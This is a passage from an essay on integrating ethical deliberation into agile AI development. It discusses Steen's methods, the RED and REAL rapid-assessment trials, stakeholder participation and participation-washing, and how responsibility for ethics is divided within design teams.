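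bidt, the Bavarian research institute that published EDAP, says the scheme requires no significant extra work. That is hard to believe of eight phases that include a survey of stakeholders' values and a plan for tests. *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (2024) praises EDAP but argues that it assumes more capable organisations than actually exist.

*From Ethical Values to Process Quality in Agile Software Engineering* (2026) offers managers a framework that links ethical values to observable indicators of quality. These indicators could help a manager see whether anything has changed, but a team may then attend only to the values it can measure.

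### Does ethics fit into small improvements?

Alexandra Morrison, a philosopher, and Charles Wallace, a computer scientist, teach ethics to engineering and computing students at Michigan Technological University. In *Iteration and inquiry* (2021), they used van de Poel and Royakkers's ethical cycle, in which students state a moral problem, analyse it, list options, evaluate them and reflect. They thought the cycle's resemblance to agile practices could make students more confident about ethics, but warned that students might treat ethics as one more function of the software, separate their duties as developers from wider moral ones, or expect every inquiry to end in a solution.

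In *Making It Strange*, Morrison and Wallace (2022) argued that critical ethical inquiry is disruptive and fits poorly with incremental refinement. User stories always focus on what the software does, and only certain people get to write them. Students also learn to remove "noise", meaning anything unpredictable, from each agile cycle, even though it may be crucial to the ethics. If a claimant says that the agency should not profile neighbourhoods at all, a team trying to finish its letter by Friday will probably dismiss the objection as noise.

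Their teaching example is more encouraging about iteration than their argument is. Wallace's students studied the US Census Bureau's decision to use differential privacy in the 2020 census, which meant adding small random errors to published figures so that nobody could identify individuals. One student began with a list of stakeholders that included the government, the American people and researchers. In a group discussion, a classmate pointed out that minority groups would be most affected, and that the bureau had communicated poorly with the National Congress of American Indians. The first student took this into account in the next version.

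Morrison and Wallace call these examples anecdotal, but a second round clearly helped this student see the problem differently. The students were revising an analysis, though, and had no product to deliver at the end of each round.

Steen would probably reply that teams have to use iteration to reconsider the problem as well as improve the solution. On this view, the fraud team should be free to conclude in its sixth sprint that the agency needs a better form and no algorithm. At the end of the Viewpoint, Steen warns that doing ethics can involve uneasy questions and awkward situations.

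Rebera's point about constraints is a serious problem for this reply. Fixed contracts, deadlines and money already spent often prevent a team from reopening the problem. Money already spent is the weakest of these reasons to continue, because the agency can't recover it either way, though the managers who approved the spending may find it hard to stop. A contract is a stronger constraint, because a supplier hired to deliver an algorithm may not get paid for redesigning a form.

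Steen could sensibly tell teams to question the problem early, before they have signed a contract or spent much, but this doesn't help with what they learn later, which is the main reason for iterating. It would be better for the contract to set dates when client and supplier can change the goal or stop at an agreed price. Developers can rarely arrange this, so it is mainly a job for managers and technology buyers.

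Gogoll proposes something similar within the project. Some agile teams discuss values and purposes in a "Sprint 0" before development starts. He argues that short cycles keep drawing attention back to what the team can deliver next, so teams should repeat Sprint 0, with "ethical interrupts" that force them to return to basic questions. Someone who controls the budget needs to attend, or the team may reach a conclusion it has no power to act on.

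### Can a monthly discussion keep up?

AI coding tools could make the timing harder. Suppose they let a team's developers make twice as many code changes, and the share they later reverse does not rise.

The steady share of reversals would be reassuring about the quality of the code, but it would be weak evidence that the changes are ethical. Developers typically reverse a change because it breaks something, and a change that flags too many people in one neighbourhood may run without errors.

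If the team used to make 100 changes a month and one in twenty raised an ethical issue, its monthly meeting had five issues to discuss, about the handful Steen recommends. If the team now makes twice as many changes and the proportion stays the same, the meeting has ten. Steen's advice to cluster issues will help if several changes raise the same one, for instance because they all use a new kind of personal data, but otherwise the team needs more time.

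A team that works this fast should also discuss some changes before a person or an AI tool writes the code. It could do so at sprint planning whenever an item uses new personal data, affects a new group of people or lets the software act without a person's approval. That would leave the monthly meeting for the larger question of whether the project still makes sense.

Faster coding could even make that question easier to ask. A team that can rebuild a feature in days loses less work by changing its mind, so sunk costs should matter less, although the contract and deadline may be as rigid as before.

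## Who takes part, and what trials of the method have shown

A discussion of whether the fraud project still makes sense will probably go differently if claimants attend. Steen wants such people to take part, and in the Viewpoint he borrows from two approaches that involve them.

Value sensitive design is a method for taking people's values into account while designing technology. Designers identify the stakeholders and the values at stake, study those values in interviews or workshops, and examine how technical choices support or undermine them. Steen takes from it the practice of bringing different stakeholders together to learn about their values. Because talk about values can stay abstract, he suggests asking what a system would enable people to do, such as live in good health or have a meaningful job.

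Responsible innovation is an effort to align research and new technology with what society needs. It has four dimensions: anticipating effects, reflecting on one's own role, including others, and responding to what they say. Steen focuses on inclusion. He thinks problems such as the climate crisis need citizens as well as people from many disciplines.

### Being asked, discussing and deciding

People can take part to different degrees. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, set out a scale from consulting people to letting them own the project. They analysed 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory AI, and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most projects consulted people on particular settings rather than giving them power over the main design decisions. The researchers often wanted to go further but lacked the time or money,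 and some used stand-ins for the people affected, including algorithmic ones.

In the fraud project, the agency would be consulting claimants if it sent 200 of them a draft letter and asked for comments. Claimants, caseworkers and developers would be deliberating if they discussed the letter together, heard each other's reasons and perhaps changed their minds. The agency would be sharing the decision if claimants had a vote or a veto on whether a flag can ever stop a payment.

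In his texts, Steen requires teams to deliberate. In the Viewpoint, he calls for dialogues that examine an issue from several sides, which a questionnaire can't provide, but he does not ask teams to share the decision. A team could follow all three of his steps, listen carefully to everybody, and still do what it had planned.

The decision should arguably stay with the team, because a public agency answers to elected politicians, and a dozen claimants in a workshop can't speak for all the others, let alone for taxpayers. But if claimants have no vote, the agency should at least tell them which of their proposals it rejected and why. Steen's demand that teams be open and accountable could include this, although he doesn't say so explicitly.

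Steen acknowledges in the Viewpoint that inclusion raises questions about power and fairness, especially about whom to invite. He tells teams to avoid "performative" approaches, presumably meaning those that invite people for appearances' sake, but he gives no test for recognising such approaches.

### A workshop of one hour

Steen tried out a short form of his approach before he published the book. In *A Method for Rapid Ethical Deliberation in Research and Innovation Projects*, Steen, Neef and Schaap (2021) describe a method they call RED, which they used on four projects at TNO, where all three worked. They thought busy researchers found existing methods too demanding. Ethical impact assessment, for example, can have six stages with pages of questions for each. They admit there is a tension between "rapid" and deliberation, which needs time, and say they chose the word to attract people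 who work in tech.

RED starts with an intake of about 30 minutes, in which one or two facilitators learn about the project from one or two members of its team. Several days later, ideally, the same people hold a workshop of about 60 minutes. The team members explain what problem they want to solve and describe a possible solution in practical terms. They name ethical issues, with the help of a list of values if they need one. The facilitators then ask questions from all four perspectives, such as:

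- How are the good and bad effects divided among different groups?
- Does the innovation affect people's fundamental rights?
- Which virtues do its users need, and will it help or hinder them?
- How could it change the way police officers and citizens treat each other?

At the end, the team members state their conclusions, remaining questions and next steps. All this leaves roughly ten minutes for each perspective.

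The four projects all concerned public safety and police work.

| Project | Perspectives that produced new insights | What the team took away |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens who hunt suspected paedophiles and arrest them | Duties, virtues | Discuss with the police how to plan such arrests together |
| Dashboard for police operators during emergencies | Consequences, virtues, relationships | Explore how the system could promote critical thinking |
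| Automatic monitoring of neighbourhood-watch groups | Duties, virtues | Ask the police which of their tasks this belongs to |
| Risk assessment for young people who may slide into crime | Consequences, duties, relationships | Ask stakeholders whether the aim is to support or to repress |

The dashboard was for operators who look up information about an incident while officers are on their way. The police were considering algorithms that would link extra data to a case. When the team discussed consequences, it saw that operators might follow the system's output unthinkingly, so it wanted the system to make them more aware of their own biases and search habits. When it discussed virtues, it noted that operators have to be both quick and careful, and that the right balance differs between a street fight and a missing person. This led to the idea that the system could help operators divide their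 time between searching for, interpreting and passing on information.

In the neighbourhood-watch project, police software would monitor WhatsApp groups in which residents warn each other, and detect incidents before anyone called the police. If a resident mentioned a suspicious van, an operator could call and ask for the licence plate. The police clearly have a duty to answer emergency calls, but the team could not say which duty this monitoring would serve. Law enforcement, criminal investigation, assistance and prevention have different mandates. The team also asked whether such a group is a private or a public space.

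These are good questions to ask before anyone writes the software. But no resident took part, and the team planned to take its question to the police. Steen and colleagues mention in a note that the police would need informed consent before joining a group. The driver of the van isn't in the group and can't consent. Someone who had been reported as suspicious for parking in the wrong street might have quickly raised this problem.

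To measure the method's effect, Steen and colleagues looked for "aha" moments, in which participants saw the project afresh or had a new idea. They recorded such moments in 10 of the 16 pairings of four projects with four perspectives. Duties and virtues each produced insights in three projects, and consequences and relationships each did so in two. Half of the 10 pairings involved virtues or relationships, which Steen says teams usually neglect, and this gives modest support for asking about all four perspectives.

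The evidence is only modest because the three researchers chose projects they expected to benefit, organised the workshops and judged which moments counted. The participants reviewed the notes, which guards against misreporting but not against overly generous judgements. There was also no comparison group, and an hour with any curious colleague might have produced as many new ideas. A fairer test would give half of the projects an ordinary review of the same length, and have the results rated by someone who doesn't know which review each project had.

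The results also consist only of ideas, questions and planned actions. Steen and colleagues say that the projects were still under way and that the method's effect on their outcomes would have been hard to isolate. The study does not show whether the dashboard made any operator think more critically.

Only TNO staff took part, so the trial did not test participation by outsiders. Steen and colleagues say that involving outsiders would raise new questions about power, which they leave for later work. They also warn that the workshop can become "a shallow exercise" if the facilitators don't make room for critical questions, and that treating one session as enough could turn into ethics washing, the use of ethics to look responsible. The people who invented the method ran the trial among colleagues who trusted them, so a manager who has only read the instructions may do less well.

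### Outsiders on TNO's advisory councils

Steen had looked at outside participation a year earlier, but in strategy rather than in projects. Dutch law requires each of TNO's units to have a council that advises it on strategy. In *Advantages and disadvantages of societal engagement*, Steen and Nauta (2020) combined a literature review with a case study of these councils, whose membership they were trying to change.

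At the start, 29 of the 58 council members came from industry and only four from civil society organisations. Seven were women. In 2018 TNO reorganised its five units into nine, which meant new councils. Steen and Nauta helped to write guidelines for a better balance of members, and TNO's executive board adopted them. Afterwards, not counting one council for which Steen and Nauta had no data, 10 of 79 members (13%, up from 7%) came from civil society and 18 were women.

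They then interviewed eight of the nine managing directors who had put the councils together. They had taken from the literature five possible advantages of involving outsiders (a better view of society's concerns, legitimacy, a strategy that fits those concerns, collaboration and clarity) and five disadvantages (effort, complexity, delay, raised expectations and risks to reputation). Many directors mentioned the first three advantages. Only one or two mentioned clarity, meaning that outsiders can help an organisation work out what it is trying to do. Steen and Nauta think TNO underuses this advantage. It is also the one closest to what Steen hopes doing ethics will achieve.

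The directors worried that a civil society organisation that joins a council might think TNO will follow its advice, when TNO can promise only to listen. Steen and Nauta's project team suggested leaving out activist groups and inviting organisations that could hold a constructive dialogue. One director decided against a somewhat activist organisation for fear that it would attend a few meetings and then leave "with a big drum roll". The organisation could still raise sensitive issues with TNO informally, outside the council.

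This makes the councils easier to run, but it excludes the people most likely to say that TNO should not do something at all. It also fits poorly with the end of the article, where Steen and Nauta draw on the philosopher Vincent Blok's call for more room for controversy and constructive conflict. Some directors looked for dissent within industry and chose members whom one director called "rebels".

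The study shows that a small intervention can change who sits on a council, but not that the new members changed TNO's strategy. The interviews were with the directors who had chosen the members, and the members from civil society could have better judged whether anyone listened to them.

### A similar method for governments

Civil servants now have a method much like RED. In *Rapid Ethics Assessment and Learning (REAL) method in policy decision-making*, Antanavičiūtė and Pykett (2026) describe how they developed it with two British organisations, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics and the Faculty of Public Health. It is meant for crises, when officials have little time. A team prepares in advance, sets the scope, assesses how a proposal will affect people, decides what to do, and revises the assessment later. REAL uses four areas of impact (respect and dignity, freedoms and capabilities,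 social and natural infrastructure, and relationships and care), whereas RED uses four ethical theories. In a June 2026 blog post, *Embedding ethics in policymaking*, Antanavičiūtė says the method takes an hour or less if a team keeps to the essential stages.

More than 170 people took part in consultations and tests of REAL, far more than in the RED study. The test scenarios were a heatwave, a cyber-attack on health and care facilities, and an outbreak of animal disease. About 100 of the participants tried a shortened version at a civil service conference, where teams had an hour to work through an invented crisis. Antanavičiūtė and Pykett concluded that an hour was not enough to learn the method, so a team that first uses it during an emergency will probably struggle. REAL has no case studies from live projects yet, and its developers are looking for public bodies to provide them. RED has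 been tried on real projects, but both methods have so far relied on professionals to imagine what other people would say.

Antanavičiūtė and Pykett acknowledge that REAL was not designed to account fully for how power shapes policy. During the pandemic, for example, private care homes could require their staff to get vaccinated, which restricted people's freedom without a direct state order. An assessment that looks mainly at what the state does could miss this. They also see a risk that officials will treat REAL as a tick-box exercise or a token gesture, and they recommend slower, public discussion where an issue needs it. A senior official at a regulator told them that public participation takes too much time and money to do well in a quick tool, and this applies to RED as well.

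The consultations changed the method. An early version used the word "solidarity", which is common in public health ethics, but officials found it politically contentious and the developers removed it. The people developers consult can evidently influence which values a tool mentions. Patients or care workers might have wanted to keep the word.

### Who has the power to act

Steen tells readers of his book that they can allocate budgets to methods like his. Rebera expects many of them to reply that they don't control budgets. He adds that funders often want precise objectives and deliverables in a grant application, so a research team may have made its most important choices before its first workshop. People without job security also take a bigger risk when they question a project's goal.

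In the book, Steen replies that people should identify what helps and what hinders them, then use the one and reduce the other. Rebera objects that this is easier said than done, and wants examples. The advisory councils are a good example. Steen and Nauta had no authority to appoint council members, but they took the opportunity the reorganisation gave them, worked with the corporate strategy department, and got their guidelines to a board that could impose them. So employees with little power can sometimes bring about change by working with people who have more. But Steen and Nauta had two advantages that a programmer on a temporary contract does not have. They were working on a three-year European project set up to promote responsible innovation, and TNO already wanted to engage with society.

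Participation can also do harm by lending legitimacy to a decision already made. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call such abuse "participation-washing". They point out that billions of web users already take part in machine learning as unpaid labour, for instance when they classify pictures to prove to a website that they are human. Short consultations, such as the workshops some cities require before they approve a building project, can also become performances in which experts ignore what they hear.

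A single workshop of the kind Steen suggests could easily go the same way. Sloane and colleagues favour long-term partnerships and want companies to budget for participation again when a product spreads to new places. If a second town buys the fraud algorithm, its claimants may have worries that nobody in the first town had.

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, read 56 guidance documents on responsible AI, surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. The documents recommend involving stakeholders, partly to shift power towards affected communities and anticipate risks. The survey and interviews suggest that companies do it mainly to please customers and comply with rules. Most of the survey's respondents came from a paid online panel, so they may not represent the industry well, but the pattern is plausible. It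 matters for Steen because he borrows from human-centred design, which already involves users. A team that interviews its customers may think this is enough participation, but in the fraud project the customer is the agency, so those interviews would leave out the claimants.

As one remedy, *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that records whom a project recruited, and whether and how their participation changed anything. This would make it harder to present a workshop that changed nothing as a success. The paper warns that organisations may concentrate on filling in the ledger's fields, so it calls for independent oversight.

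Steen has less to say about false legitimacy than about budgets. His best reply is in the article with Nauta, where they turn another study's list of ways to do engagement badly into advice. Organisers should involve people before making the decision, be willing to listen, invite a diverse group, let participants help to frame the issue, and make the exchange part of the research and development. These conditions are more useful than a general warning about performative inclusion because a team can fail them. The fraud team would fail the first if it invited claimants only after the agency had signed the contract for an algorithm. But the conditions depend on the organisers' good will, since participants can't do much if the organisers stop listening.

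### Who should carry the responsibility

Participation can mislead a team even when everyone is sincere. Shilton and Anderson, in *Blended, not Bossy*, describe a research team in Los Angeles that was developing an app to record cyclists' routes. In focus groups, very few cyclists worried about privacy, although the app would reveal where they lived and worked. Some developers took this as evidence that users didn't care. But the prototypes had shown the cyclists only the screens, not how the system stored the data or how easily someone could steal or sell it. This is a real case resembling Gogoll's imaginary one, in which a developer knows about a data risk that users never hear of.

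Shilton and Anderson compare four ways to assign responsibility for ethics in a design team. Users can speak for their own values, but may not know enough about the technology, as with the cyclists. An ethics specialist on the team can spot conflicts that others miss, but needs months to understand a new system and often years to gain the developers' trust. The specialist may also bring a fixed list of values. Developers can also find issues in their ordinary work. In the laboratory that built the cycling app, developers tested such systems on themselves and saw what others could infer from data about their location, meals and sleep. But developers are likely to miss what someone trained in ethics would see.

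The fourth way relies on leaders who care about ethics and know how to act on it. At least three senior researchers in the same laboratory used persuasion, their authority and their control over funding to influence how projects treated people. The laboratory's leaders also began requiring an ethics check before anyone could use its equipment.

Shilton and Anderson conclude that teams need all four. This fits Steen's process, in which a facilitator does part of the specialist's job in much less time. Cyclists, specialists and developers can all notice a problem, but only someone with authority can make a check compulsory or pay for a redesign.

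This suggests an answer to Rebera's question about where the powerless employee's responsibility ends. Developers should explain what the system does with people's data, including what doesn't appear on any screen. Facilitators should make sure somebody asks the awkward questions. Whoever controls the money should provide time for the discussion and respond to its results with reasons. An employee who has clearly explained a problem to that person has usually done what Steen can fairly ask, unless the harm is serious enough to justify refusing the work or going to a regulator.
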